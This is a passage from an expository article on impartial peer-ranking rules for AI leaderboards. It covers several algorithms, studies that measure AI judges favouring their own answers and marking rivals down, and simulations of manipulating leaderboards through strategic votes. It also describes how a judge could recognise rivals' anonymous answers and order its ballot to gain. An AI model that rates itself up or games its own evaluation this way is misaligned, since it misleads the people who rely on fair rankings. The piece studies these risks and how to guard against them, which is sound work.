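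This seems a harsh standard for a profile so close to a tie. B's swap changes two entries of the comparison matrix by 1/12 each, and Borda itself then moves B from one end of the list to the other. Kahng and colleagues therefore borrow a second measure from numerical computing. A rule $g$ has *backward error* $(\Delta_P, \Delta_B)$ if, with probability at least $1-\Delta_P$, it puts every model exactly where $f$ would have put it after a change of less than $\Delta_B$ in each entry of the matrix. *Mixed error* $(\Delta_P, \Delta_B, \Delta_F)$ combines the two measures, so $g$ only has to put each model within $\Delta_F \cdot n$ places of where $f$ would have put it after such a change.

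Backward error is a lenient measure because it allows a different altered matrix for each model. The small changes that justify A's position might be incompatible with those that justify B's. It is an open problem whether the results below still hold if a single altered matrix has to account for the whole ranking.

### Two halves that rank each other

NAIVE-BIPARTITE is the simplest of the three algorithms:

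1. Split the models at random into two halves, X and Y.
2. Apply the ordinary rule to the ballots from X, and keep the order it gives to the models in Y.
3. Apply the rule to the ballots from Y, and keep the order it gives to the models in X.
4. Interlace the two orders, so that the best of Y comes first, the best of X second, the second best of Y third, and so on.

A model's ballot affects only the order of the other half, and the draw fixes which positions each half gets, so the rule is impartial. With an odd number of models, the larger half must take positions 1, 3, 5 and so on. The published listing gives these positions to the smaller half, which leaves the last position empty.

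Interlacing treats the two halves as equally strong. If the six best of twelve models are all in Y, the sixth best finishes eleventh. Even when all twelve judges submit the same ranking, only one of the 924 possible splits reproduces it. The output is usually close to the unanimous ranking, though, with an average of about 90% of pairs in the right order across all splits. The average is 84% for six models, the size of the panel on which Gao and colleagues used the Kemeny rule, and 95% for forty.

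The rule also discards most of the judges' comparisons. Each of the twelve ballots orders 66 pairs of models, but the rule uses only the 15 pairs within the other half. A designer can avoid this by making the draw first and asking each model to rank only the six answers from the other half. *On Strategyproof Conference Peer Review* (2018) describes a similar method for papers, called Divide-and-Rank. Reviewers in each group assess only papers from the other group, so interlacing can't contradict any comparison that a reviewer made.

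Divide-and-Rank also keeps reviewers away from every paper with which they have a conflict of interest, and the same idea works for models from one developer. If twelve models are split in half at random, two models from the same developer land in opposite halves with probability 6/11, and each can then raise the other. If the designer instead draws only from splits that keep each developer's models together, those models' joint ballots affect only the other half. The rule is then group impartial for every developer, as long as the developers can be divided into two groups with the right number of models in each.

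Kahng and colleagues call the algorithm naive because it has no good guarantee for pairwise rules in general. Their counterexample is an artificial rule that always puts model 1 a third of the way down the list, which is fourth place in a panel of twelve. The rule fills the other places from the top, starting with the models that at least one judge prefers to model 1. In the profile they chose, every judge ranks itself first and model 1 next. When the other half's judges place model 1, the rule therefore puts those judges' own models at the top, and model 1 comes out ahead of everyone in its own half. NAIVE-BIPARTITE then puts model 1 first or second every time. Nobody would use such a rule, but it shows why a theorem covering every pairwise rule needs a different algorithm.

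### Groups and a table of probabilities

The k-PARTITE algorithm splits the models into $k$ groups and lets every group rank all the models. It then turns these rankings into probabilities. With groups of equal size, it works as follows:

1. Apply the ordinary rule to each group's ballots separately, which gives $k$ rankings.
2. For each model, look at the rankings from the $k-1$ groups that don't contain it. Each of these groups gives the model a probability of $1/k$ of landing exactly where the group ranked it.
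3. Each of these groups also spreads a further probability of $1/(k(k-1))$ evenly over the positions where it ranked its own members.
4. Draw a ranking in which every model has the probabilities from steps 2 and 3.

Step 3 fills gaps. A group may not place its own members, so the positions it gave them would otherwise go unused.

Take four models and two groups, {A, B} and {C, D}. Suppose A and B's ballots produce the ranking A, C, B, D, and C and D's produce C, A, B, D. Only the second ranking counts for A. It puts A second, so A gets second place with probability 1/2, and it puts C and D first and fourth, so A gets each of those places with probability 1/4. The full table is:

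| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| D | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Drawing each model's position separately could put two models in the same place. But every row and every column of this table adds up to 1, which makes it a *doubly stochastic* matrix. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that some lottery over complete rankings has exactly these probabilities. To find one, a program picks a ranking whose entries in the table are all above zero, gives it a weight equal to the smallest of those entries, subtracts that weight from each of them, and repeats until nothing is left. Here, one solution gives each of these four rankings a probability of 1/4:

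- A, C, B, D
- C, A, B, D
- B, C, D, A
- D, A, C, B

Both groups rank D last, yet D wins a quarter of the time. Such results are rarer with more groups, because a model is placed exactly where some group ranked it with probability $(k-1)/k$. But with twelve models and four groups, each model still has a one-in-four chance of being placed somewhere else, so on average three of the twelve are out of place even when all the judges agree.

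How to run a ballot-replacement test depends on the algorithm. In NAIVE-BIPARTITE, a tester can fix the random split and check that a new ballot doesn't change its author's position. In k-PARTITE, a new ballot leaves its author's probability of getting each position unchanged, but it changes the lottery over complete rankings, so the author's position may change even if both runs use the same random numbers.

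### A committee with reserved positions

Like the earlier rule with three decisive judges, COMMITTEE has a few models decide one another's positions and then order the other models. It reserves positions for each committee member in advance so that no two members are assigned the same one.

1. Draw $k$ committee members at random and number them 1 to $k$.
2. Reserve positions $i$, $i+k$, $i+2k$ and so on for member $i$.
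3. Apply the ordinary rule to the ballots of the other committee members to find member $i$'s position, and move the member to the nearest reserved position.
4. Apply the rule to all the committee's ballots, and put the remaining models into the free positions in the resulting order.

Suppose a panel has six models, the ordinary rule is Borda, and the draw makes A, B and C committee members 1, 2 and 3. They submit these ballots:

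| Judge | 5 points | 4 points | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | D | B | C | E | F |
| B | D | A | B | E | F | C |
| C | D | A | B | C | E | F |

- **A:** B's and C's ballots give D 10 points, A 8 and B 6, so A is second. A's reserved positions are 1 and 4, and A takes position 1.
- **B:** A's and C's ballots give A and D 9 points each and B 6, so B is third. B's reserved positions are 2 and 5, and B takes position 2.
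- **C:** A's and B's ballots give C 2 points, which puts C fifth, between E with 3 and F with 1. C's reserved positions are 3 and 6, and C takes position 6.

Positions 3, 4 and 5 remain for D, E and F. The whole committee gives them 14, 4 and 1 points, so the output is A, B, D, E, F, C.

D has the most points from the committee, but it finishes third because A and B each moved up to the nearest reserved position. The reserved positions also limit the committee members, so B could not have finished first in this draw, however good its answers were. The draw numbers the members at random, so every model faces the same risk beforehand.

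A larger committee gives each member fewer reserved positions, while a smaller one represents the panel less well. With twelve models, a committee of three and unanimous ballots, the output keeps about 97% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 90% for NAIVE-BIPARTITE. Three judges are enough when everyone agrees, but they can misrepresent a divided panel. If eight of twelve judges prefer A to B and the other four prefer B, three judges drawn at random have a majority for B about 24% of the time. Six judges have a majority for B only 3% of the time, although they split evenly another 24% of the time.

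### The guarantees for a panel of twelve

The theorems for k-PARTITE and COMMITTEE rest on a bound for sampling. If an algorithm draws $t$ judges at random from a panel of $n$, the probability that any entry of their comparison matrix differs from the full panel's by $\varepsilon$ or more is less than

$$n^2 \exp\left(-\frac{t\varepsilon^2}{2}\right).$$

In a large panel, a random group's opinion is therefore a good substitute for the whole panel's. The theorem for k-PARTITE uses $k = \lfloor (n/\ln n)^{1/3} \rfloor$ groups and bounds the backward error by $(4/k, 4/k)$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows.

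With twelve models, $(12/\ln 12)^{1/3}$ is about 1.69, so the theorem prescribes one group. This group contains every model, so there are no outside judges to place anyone. The bound on the probability of failure is then 4, which is uninformative. It first falls below 1 at 842 participants, where $k$ reaches 5. Even there, the guaranteed probability of success is only 0.2, and success allows the share of judges preferring one model to another to change by up to 0.8. Lowering both the failure bound and the allowed change to 0.1 takes 40 groups and about 876,000 participants.

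For COMMITTEE, the theorem gives a mixed error of at most $(\varepsilon, \varepsilon, (k+1)/n)$ with a committee of size

$$k = 1 + \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\left(\frac{n^3}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

Even a very loose error of $\varepsilon = 0.5$ requires about 66 committee members when there are twelve models. A panel needs at least 122 participants to fill the committee it requires, and at that size every participant is on it. A more general version of the bound lets the designer choose $k$ freely, but this doesn't help. With all twelve models on the committee and $\varepsilon = 1$, the bound on the probability of failure is still about 7.7.

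The algorithms may still work well with twelve models. The bounds cover every pairwise rule and every profile, and they add up the risk for every pair of models as if the failures never overlapped. A leaderboard of AI models is too small for these bounds to be informative, so useful evidence has to come from simulations and experiments.

### Simulations with 8 to 40 players

Kahng and colleagues compared the three algorithms with the Kemeny rule on simulated panels of 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40 players. They calculated each ranking's *Kemeny approximation ratio*, which is the number of pairwise comparisons on the ballots that the ranking agrees with, divided by the number for the Kemeny ranking, which is the highest possible. In the three-model example above, the Kemeny ranking A, B, C agrees with 6 of the 9 comparisons, so a ranking that agrees with 5 has a ratio of 5/6, or 0.83.

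The ballots came from the *Mallows model*, which starts from a base ranking $\tau^*$ and makes a ballot less likely the further it is from that ranking:

$$\Pr[\sigma_i] \propto \phi^{\,d(\sigma_i,\tau^*)}$$

Here $d$ is the Kendall tau distance. The ballots are identical at $\phi = 0$ and completely random at $\phi = 1$. At $\phi = 0.3$, the setting the paper discusses in most detail, each additional reversed pair makes a ballot 0.3 times as likely.

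All three algorithms came close to Kemeny, and came closer as the number of players grew. k-PARTITE's results varied by far the most, because it sometimes puts a player in an essentially random position. This hurt most when the ballots were similar, since a random position is then a clear mistake. COMMITTEE did better with an eighth of the players on the committee than with a quarter, but the difference shrank as the ballots became more varied and the larger committee's extra opinions became more useful.

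These ratios need a baseline, since even a random ranking agrees with half of the comparisons. Kahng and colleagues put the baseline at 0.65 for $\phi = 0.3$, on the assumption that a ballot agrees with the base ranking on any given pair with probability 0.77. But that probability holds only for models next to each other in the base ranking. Ballots seldom reverse models that are far apart. A formula in Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, gives the average number of reversed pairs:

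$$\mathbb{E}[d] = \frac{n\phi}{1-\phi} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{i\,\phi^i}{1-\phi^i}$$

For twelve models and $\phi = 0.3$, this is 4.4 of the 66 pairs, so a ballot agrees with the base ranking on about 93% of pairs. A random ranking then has a ratio of about 0.54, so the algorithms beat chance by more than the published baseline suggests.

Larger panels did better partly because their ballots were much easier to merge. At $\phi = 0.3$, a ballot reverses 9.5% of pairs on average with 8 players but only 2.1% with 40. Boehmer and colleagues warn against comparing panels of different sizes at a fixed $\phi$, and found that real rankings fit a version of the model that holds the average share of reversed pairs constant. Interlacing also does less damage in a longer list, so part of the improvement is real.

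AI judges probably disagree more than these simulated ones at $\phi = 0.3$. In the clinical study described earlier, removing the scoring criteria made judges reverse 8.5% of the pairs in their own rankings of eight answers, and that figure excludes disagreement between judges. The results for higher values of $\phi$ are therefore more relevant to AI panels, and Kahng and colleagues describe them as qualitatively similar to those at $\phi = 0.3$. The simulated judges also had no tendency to favour themselves.

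### A test with human judges

In *HirePeer*, Kotturi, Kahng and colleagues tested the algorithms on people competing for money. Fifty workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk wrote advice for newcomers to the site, and each then made 50 comparisons between pieces by others in the group. The ten highest-ranked authors earned bonuses of up to $10. The researchers told these workers that their judgments could not affect their own rank. A second group of fifty did the same task without being told this, and the researchers used the ordinary Kemeny rule to combine its comparisons.

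Fifty outside workers with no stake in the result judged a set of 50 comparisons as a benchmark for the two groups. A ranking scored 100% if it agreed with the majority of outsiders every time, and it lost fewer points for contradicting a narrow majority than a wide one. On average, the majority included 75% of the outsiders. A random ranking would therefore score about 67%, and reversing a typical comparison lowers the score by about 1.3 points. The last column below converts the scores into reversals at that rate.

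| Rule | Accuracy | Equivalent reversals out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny (not impartial) | 96.7% | 3 |
| NAIVE-BIPARTITE | 88.8% | 8 |
| COMMITTEE | 80.4% | 15 |
| k-PARTITE | 78.3% | 16 |
| Random ranking | about 67% | 25 |

NAIVE-BIPARTITE, the only algorithm not supported by a theorem, did best, with a loss of 8 percentage points that Kotturi and colleagues describe as modest. COMMITTEE and k-PARTITE finished closer to a random ranking than to a perfect one, which is much worse than the simulations suggest.

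The comparison isn't entirely fair to the impartial rules, because they were run on different ballots. Workers in the impartial group were less likely to think that their effort affected their own ranking, and Kotturi and colleagues suspect that they judged less carefully as a result. The data were also sparser than full rankings. Each simulated panel used 25 comparisons from each of 35 workers, so a small committee would have had few comparisons to use. Twelve AI models can easily rank all the answers to hundreds of questions, so COMMITTEE might do better there.

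An earlier experiment with 170 people gave a reason to tell the workers about the rule. Participants edited a product review and then ranked it among others, with a bonus if it placed high. The review belonged in sixth place, but participants who heard nothing about impartiality put it at 4.3 on average. Those who were told that their ranking could not affect their own review's place, and so knew that exaggerating would not help them, put it at 5.5.

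### When the judges share their mistakes

The theorems don't assume that judges make independent mistakes. The sampling bound treats the ballots as fixed, and the only randomness is in which judges are drawn. The bound therefore still holds if several models were trained on the same data and misjudge the same answers.

Shared opinions make the imitation easier. If all twelve ballots are identical, any three judges have the same comparison matrix as the full panel, so the draw adds no sampling error. But shared biases harm the rule that the algorithms imitate. If ten of twelve judges overrate long answers, Borda and Kemeny will too, and a faithful impartial copy will reproduce the mistake. This can matter a great deal, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

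## How AI judges treat their own answers and their rivals'

Impartial rules stop a judge from improving its own place by ranking its own answer too high or a rival's too low, deliberately or not. But the two errors affect the rest of the ballot differently. Suppose the fair ranking of five models is B, C, A, D, E. If judge A moves itself to the top, its ballot becomes A, B, C, D, E, and the four rivals are still in the right order. If A instead moves B to the bottom, its ballot becomes C, A, D, E, B, which wrongly puts C, D and E above B. The first error doesn't affect a rule that uses only the order of A's rivals, but the second makes its information about B wrong.

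### First place by marking the others down

In *K-Bench*, the test of nine models on scientific tasks, two of the three judges were also contestants: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.5. The third judge, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, did not compete. The researchers ran the test in August 2026, removed the models' names from everything the judges saw, and had each judge open the files a model had produced before giving an overall mark from 0 to 10. These are Sol's average marks for the six strongest models:

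| Model | Average of the other two judges | Sol's mark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.11 | 7.90 | −0.21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.22 | 6.40 | −1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.60 | 7.17 | −0.43 |
| Kimi K3 | 7.68 | 6.15 | −1.53 |
| Grok 4.5 | 7.36 | 6.15 | −1.21 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.36 | 4.80 | −1.56 |

Sol scored itself slightly lower than the other judges did, but it still ranked itself first because it scored its rivals lower by a much wider margin. For example, Claude Opus 5 got 6.40 from Sol, 8.15 from Grok and 8.29 from Qwen.

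To separate self-preference from general strictness, *K-Bench* takes the gap between a judge's mark for itself and its average mark for everyone else, and subtracts the same gap as the other judges see it. For Sol, this gives

$$(7.90 - 5.06) - (8.10 - 6.09) = 0.83.$$

The result for Grok is only 0.11. Sol's figure is probably too low, because the three weakest models score so near the bottom of the scale that even a harsh judge can't lower their scores much. Sol marked down the four models in the table from other developers by 1.53 points on average. It favoured itself by about 1.3 points relative to those models, and Luna, OpenAI's other entry, by 1.1.

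These marks also allow a ballot-replacement test. The published leaderboard averages all three judges and puts Sol first, with 8.04 to Opus's 7.61. If Sol had given Opus anything above 7.67, which is still half a point less than the other judges gave it, Opus would have come first. Leaving out Sol's mark for itself, the fix that Margalit and colleagues use, would have raised Sol's average to 8.11 and widened its lead from 0.42 to 0.49.

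Sol's marks may have been justified. No human scored any of the work, and the judges disagreed most about scientific accuracy, where a strict judge may notice more errors. Sol also doesn't appear to have singled out its closest rival, since it marked down Gemini 3.6 Flash, which finished sixth, almost as heavily as it did Opus.

### One answer on its author's ballot and on everyone else's

*K-Bench* can't show how common this is, because only two of its judges mark their own answers. The clinical study by Ansari and colleagues covers eight judges, all of which are also contestants. Its main measure is the average position the other seven judges give an answer, minus the position given by the model that wrote it. Both positions are for the same answer, so a model doesn't get a positive result merely by writing well.

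The table breaks down by judge the average of 1.22 positions mentioned earlier. The position of each author's answer on its own ballot is calculated from the share of rival answers the author ranked below it. The last column compares marks, on a scale from 0 to 5, instead of ranks.

| Judge | Own answer on own ballot | Same answer on other ballots | Bias in positions | Bias in marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
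| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Terra shows the same pattern as Sol's marks in *K-Bench*. It gave its own answers lower marks than the other judges did, which alone would suggest modesty, but it still ranked them at or near the top because it marked its rivals' answers even more harshly.

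Claude Opus 5 has a middling bias of 0.97, which is close to the maximum possible for it. The other judges already placed its answers second on average, so it could rank them only about one position higher. A strong model's bias can therefore look small on this measure.

The bias persisted even when the judges could not see the models' names and were told not to guess who wrote what. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 questions, the bias fell by only 0.09 positions. Without the marking criteria, the bias was 1.26 positions. It also depends on the task. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the average bias was only 0.53 to 0.62 positions, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw. Sol's was between 0.73 and 1.20, compared with 2.94 on single questions.

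The comparison slightly exaggerates the bias because the other judges favour themselves too. When a judge moves its own answer up one position, it pushes another answer down one, and with eight answers this adds a seventh to the average bias. Without that addition, the average is about 1.07 positions. A larger uncertainty is that physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study measures how far a judge departs from its peers rather than from the truth.

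### Bias, or a judge that can't tell?

A model that gets a question wrong may vote for its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, whoever wrote the answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested how much apparent self-preference this explains. Their control works as follows:

1. Take the questions on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference answer from another model, according to an answer key or to models that aren't in the test.
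2. Record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over the reference.
3. Replace the judge's answer with one from a third model that also lost to the reference, and record the probability that the judge votes for that answer.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first. Only this difference counts as self-preference.

The researchers reran four earlier studies this way, with 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. About half of the original results were no longer statistically significant.

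Judges vary a good deal around the average. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, only 0.3 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own wrong answers 62% of the time, 19.3 points more often than for other models'. Within the Qwen2.5 family, this gap rose steadily with size, from 2.8 points for the smallest model tested on MMLU to 19.3 for the largest. On news summaries, however, GPT-4 favoured its own losing summaries less than it favoured other models'.

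This average doesn't justify discounting the newer results by nine-tenths. Roytburg and colleagues tested mostly small or old models, such as Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-3.5, and the larger models in their sample tended to keep more of the bias. Confusion also can't explain the biggest effect in the clinical study. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average. The other judges put Sol's answers at 4.7, so ranking at random would have given Sol a bias of about 0.2 positions, not 2.9.

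It is still plausible that judges favor their own answers because the same beliefs shape both their answers and their judgments. A model that believes one treatment is best will recommend it and then prefer the answer that recommends it, even if it doesn't recognize its own writing. Whatever the cause, the judge's own answer gets the same undeserved boost in the merged ranking.

A judge that can't tell its own wrong answers from right ones will probably have the same trouble with its rivals' answers. An impartial rule prevents the judge from benefiting when it misjudges its own answers, but still uses its mistaken judgments of rivals.

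### What Kemeny does to self-preference

Gao and colleagues tested whether the merging rule can handle self-preference. They compared four ways of turning their six models' ballots into positions. In *self-ranking*, a model gets the place it gave itself. In *peer ranking*, it gets the average of the places the other five gave it. *Self-inclusive aggregation* applies the Kemeny rule to the complete ballots, and *self-free aggregation* applies it after deleting each judge's placement of itself.

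On a set of general questions, models placed themselves an average of 0.43 positions higher than their peers placed them. Removing these self-placements changed a model's average position in the Kemeny ranking by only 0.11. Kemeny rankings that included self-placements agreed with human preferences at least as well as those that didn't. Gao and colleagues conclude that the Kemeny rule substantially reduces the influence of self-preference.

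Kemeny uses only the number of judges who prefer one model to another, so a judge that ranks itself far above a rival has the same effect on that pair as one that ranks itself just above. If four of the other five judges prefer the rival, the self-vote changes nothing. In the *K-Bench* marks, for example, Grok and Qwen ranked the nine models in the same order, with Opus first. When two of three ballots are identical, Kemeny returns that ranking, so Sol's ballot could not affect the result. Borda would have tied Sol and Opus at 22 points each.

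This is robustness, which depends on the profile, whereas an impartial rule's guarantee holds for every profile. When the other judges are closely divided about a pair, a single ballot can still decide its order, as in the earlier three-model example where B moved from second to first under Kemeny by changing its own ballot. Gao and colleagues also obtained their averages by deleting all the self-placements at once, which differs from the ballot-replacement test and leaves every judge's order of its rivals unchanged.

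Even with this milder change, self-placements decided first place on one set of maths questions. These are the average positions of the top two models, where lower is better:

| Method | GPT-4o (November 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Self-ranking | 2.08 | 3.22 |
| Peer ranking | 2.74 | 2.55 |
| Kemeny with self-placements | 2.25 | 2.37 |
| Kemeny without self-placements | 2.51 | 2.33 |

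GPT-4o ranked itself higher than its peers ranked it, while Claude ranked itself lower than its peers did. GPT-4o comes first if these self-rankings are counted, and Claude comes first if they are excluded. The margins are small and might not hold up with a larger set of questions, but the choice of ranking rule matters most when the results are close.

All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may favour themselves more. The clinical study found an average self-preference of 1.22 positions among eight models, compared with 0.43 among the six here, although the tasks also differ. Gao and colleagues took the ballots as given and left strategic behaviour to future work.

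### How far votes between rivals can move a model

A voter who does act strategically can achieve a lot without ever voting on the model it wants to promote. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, measured this with a public set of about 100,000 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers. The set covers 55 models. Like many leaderboards, the site fits the *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\xi_i$ such that

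$$\Pr[A \text{ beats } B] = \frac{e^{\xi_A}}{e^{\xi_A} + e^{\xi_B}}.$$

A vote for C over B lowers B's fitted strength. If B was just above A, this can put A ahead of B, even though A was not part of the comparison.

Fleisig and colleagues explain the weakness using an earlier result that Bradley–Terry implicitly ranks models by their Borda count. In the simplest case, where every pair of models is compared equally often, the fitted strengths order the models by total wins, as Borda does. The earlier trick of ranking the weakest rival first and the strongest last therefore works on these leaderboards too.

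Two strategies for raising a target model's rank were tested on a series of random pairs, with at most 10,000 strategic votes, or about a tenth of the total. The slower strategy works out which vote would help the target most for each pair. It raised models by up to 20 places, and 23 of the 55 rose by more than ten. The faster strategy votes for the target whenever it appears and otherwise for the worse of the two models. It raised models by up to 15 places and got 15 of them into the top five, compared with eight for the slower strategy.

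These totals include some votes on the target itself. But if the pairs are drawn evenly, each model appears in fewer than 4% of them, so most of the votes compared two of the target's rivals. Moving up two or three places often took less than 2% of the votes. The models that moved most easily ranked just below a cluster of others with slightly higher scores.

These attacks were simulated on stored data, with imaginary users rather than competing models as the attackers. A judge on a peer panel of twelve needs no fake accounts and supplies about 8% of the ballots from the start, nearly as much as the largest attack here. It would still have to recognise its rivals' anonymous answers. Fleisig and colleagues could identify open-weight models with over 80% precision by checking which model gave the text the highest probability. For models available only through a paid interface, a simpler comparison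 of texts reached roughly 40% to 50%, still better than chance.

### Manipulation on purpose

People do manipulate peer rankings when they have something to gain. Olckers and Walsh describe several studies that separate this from ordinary bad judgment by varying what is at stake:

- Employees gave lower grades to colleagues who were eligible for the same promotion, and tended to inflate the grades of colleagues who weren't.
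- In a laboratory art competition, participants marked down their direct competitors when the winners had to share a prize. When everyone good enough could win the full prize, they didn't.
- Participants who prepared letters for posting undercounted one another's letters and gave lower marks for quality when the reports decided a bonus. They relied more on the quality marks, where a false report is harder to catch.
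- Entrepreneurs in India ranked one another less accurately when the rankings affected who got a business grant, and they moved friends and relatives up.

In another experiment, researchers encouraged participants to manipulate their rankings, but many didn't know how to do this well and simply reversed them. Reversing can hurt a participant near the bottom, because it raises the other weak candidates, who are that participant's closest competitors. The best ballot puts the nearest competitors last and the most distant ones first. Most participants found this strategy after some prompting and a few practice rounds against honest bots.

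The measurements of AI judges described above include no such comparison. The clinical judges were told to act as an expert physician, with no mention of a stake in the result. They showed bias anyway, which is good evidence that much of it is unintended. This does not show what the same models would do if they knew that their rankings affected their own place. Researchers could test this directly by having each model rank the same answers twice and telling it about the stake only once, much as Kotturi and colleagues varied what they told human participants.

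*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether a model can find a ballot that would produce a winner it prefers. Each test gives the model its true preferences, the ballots of four other voters, the voting rule and the order for breaking ties. A program then tries every ballot the model could submit and records which ones would produce such a winner.

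The benchmark has 600 small elections with three to five candidates, under five voting rules that include Borda. A voter can gain by casting a false ballot in exactly half of them, and the other half can show whether a model misreports even when it gains nothing. Different versions of the instructions tell the model to vote honestly, tell it to aim for the best achievable winner, stress that honesty matters in collective decisions, or cast it as an expert in voting theory.

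The paper reports no results for any language model, only baselines for the 300 elections that a voter can manipulate. An honest voter never finds a profitable false ballot, a voter choosing at random finds one 22% of the time, and the exhaustive search always finds one. Under Borda, random choice succeeds only 13% of the time, so a high score there would be harder to explain by luck.

The test would need to change to fit peer ranking, because its voters care about who wins and aren't candidates themselves. A peer judge would need the goal of improving its own position, and the program would have to check that position under every ballot. For a Borda panel, the greedy method described earlier already finds the best ballot in a few steps, so a model that can write and run a short program would hardly need to find it by reasoning.

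### What an impartial rule leaves in place

Impartiality removes what a judge could gain from misreporting, but it doesn't correct an unintended bias, because the rule still uses the judge's ballot to place other models. Converting the *K-Bench* marks into rankings shows these two effects separately. The table gives only the top five places because the last four are the same for all three judges.

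| Position | Sol's ballot | Grok's and Qwen's ballots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
| 4 | Kimi K3 (tied) | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| 5 | Grok 4.5 (tied) | Grok 4.5 |

Sol's ballot reverses three pairs. It puts Sol above Opus, and it puts Luna above both Opus and Kimi K3. Under an impartial rule, Sol can't gain a place from these reversals. But a rule that uses Sol's ballot to order its rivals will count the two reversals involving Luna without correcting them, so Opus and Kimi K3 could each lose a place to Luna.

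Favouring a model from the same developer may be common. In the clinical study, judges ranked their own developer's two answers 1.27 positions higher than judges from other developers did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each judge's opinion of its own answer. But if judges had shown no preference for their sibling model, averaging the two answers should have roughly halved the figure, to about 0.6. If the average weights both judges and both answers equally, it implies that judges also favoured their sibling's answer by more than one position. Ordinary impartiality permits this, just as it permits people to move their relatives up a list.

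Impartial rules can even give such a bias more weight. Under Borda with a panel of twelve, each judge's ballot is one of about twelve that determine a rival's place. Suppose instead that a rule randomly draws three decisive judges, including Sol, and orders the remaining models, including Luna, by Borda points on those three ballots. Sol's ballot is then one of only three that determine Luna's place among those models.

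## What correlation between judges changes

An impartial rule stays impartial however correlated its judges are. Impartiality restricts how the rule's outputs can differ between any two profiles that differ in one ballot, and correlation changes only how likely each profile is. The same goes for monotonicity, weak unanimity and individual full rank, which must also hold whichever profiles are likely.

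Correlation still matters for two reasons. Judges that make the same mistakes give the rule less information than the same number of independent judges would. Impartiality also covers only changes to one ballot while the others stay fixed, but two copies of a model, or two models from one developer, may well change their ballots together.

### The effective number of judges

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured the loss of information on a simple task. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer for each pair was the majority label from 100 people. The error correlation, which measures how much two judges err on the same items, averaged 0.391 across the 36 pairs of judges.

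The *Kish formula* turns this average into an effective number of judges. If $k$ judges have equally variable errors, with variance $s^2$ and average correlation $\bar\phi$, the variance of their average error is

$$\frac{s^2}{k}\big(1+(k-1)\bar\phi\big).$$

For $m$ independent judges it would be $s^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.18.$$

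Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the formula caps the effective number at $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly reduced their effective number, to 1.94. Groups of ten human labels did better, with effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8 across three similar tasks.

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and they were right on 290, or 90.9%. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong label. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation with independent judges.

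The formula also applies to impartial rules that use only three decisive judges. At the same correlation, three judges have an effective number of $3/1.782$, or about 1.7, while a full panel of twelve has about 2.3. Ignoring nine of the twelve ballots therefore loses about a quarter of the information, compared with three-quarters if the judges were independent. This favours such rules, although they still give more weight to each decisive judge's favouritism.

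These numbers come from classifications, not rankings. Unlike a label, which is either right or wrong, a ballot of twelve models orders 66 pairs and may get only a few of them wrong. The closest evidence is that the same nine judges had an effective number of 1.99 on RewardBench, a set of paired answers in which one is known to be better. The pairs on a single ballot also depend on one another, so 1.7 is only a rough guide for three decisive judges.

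#### Different companies, same mistakes

Choosing judges from different developers doesn't remove the correlation between them. In *Nine Judges*, pairs of models from the same family had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all of models from different companies, with the highest correlation, 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

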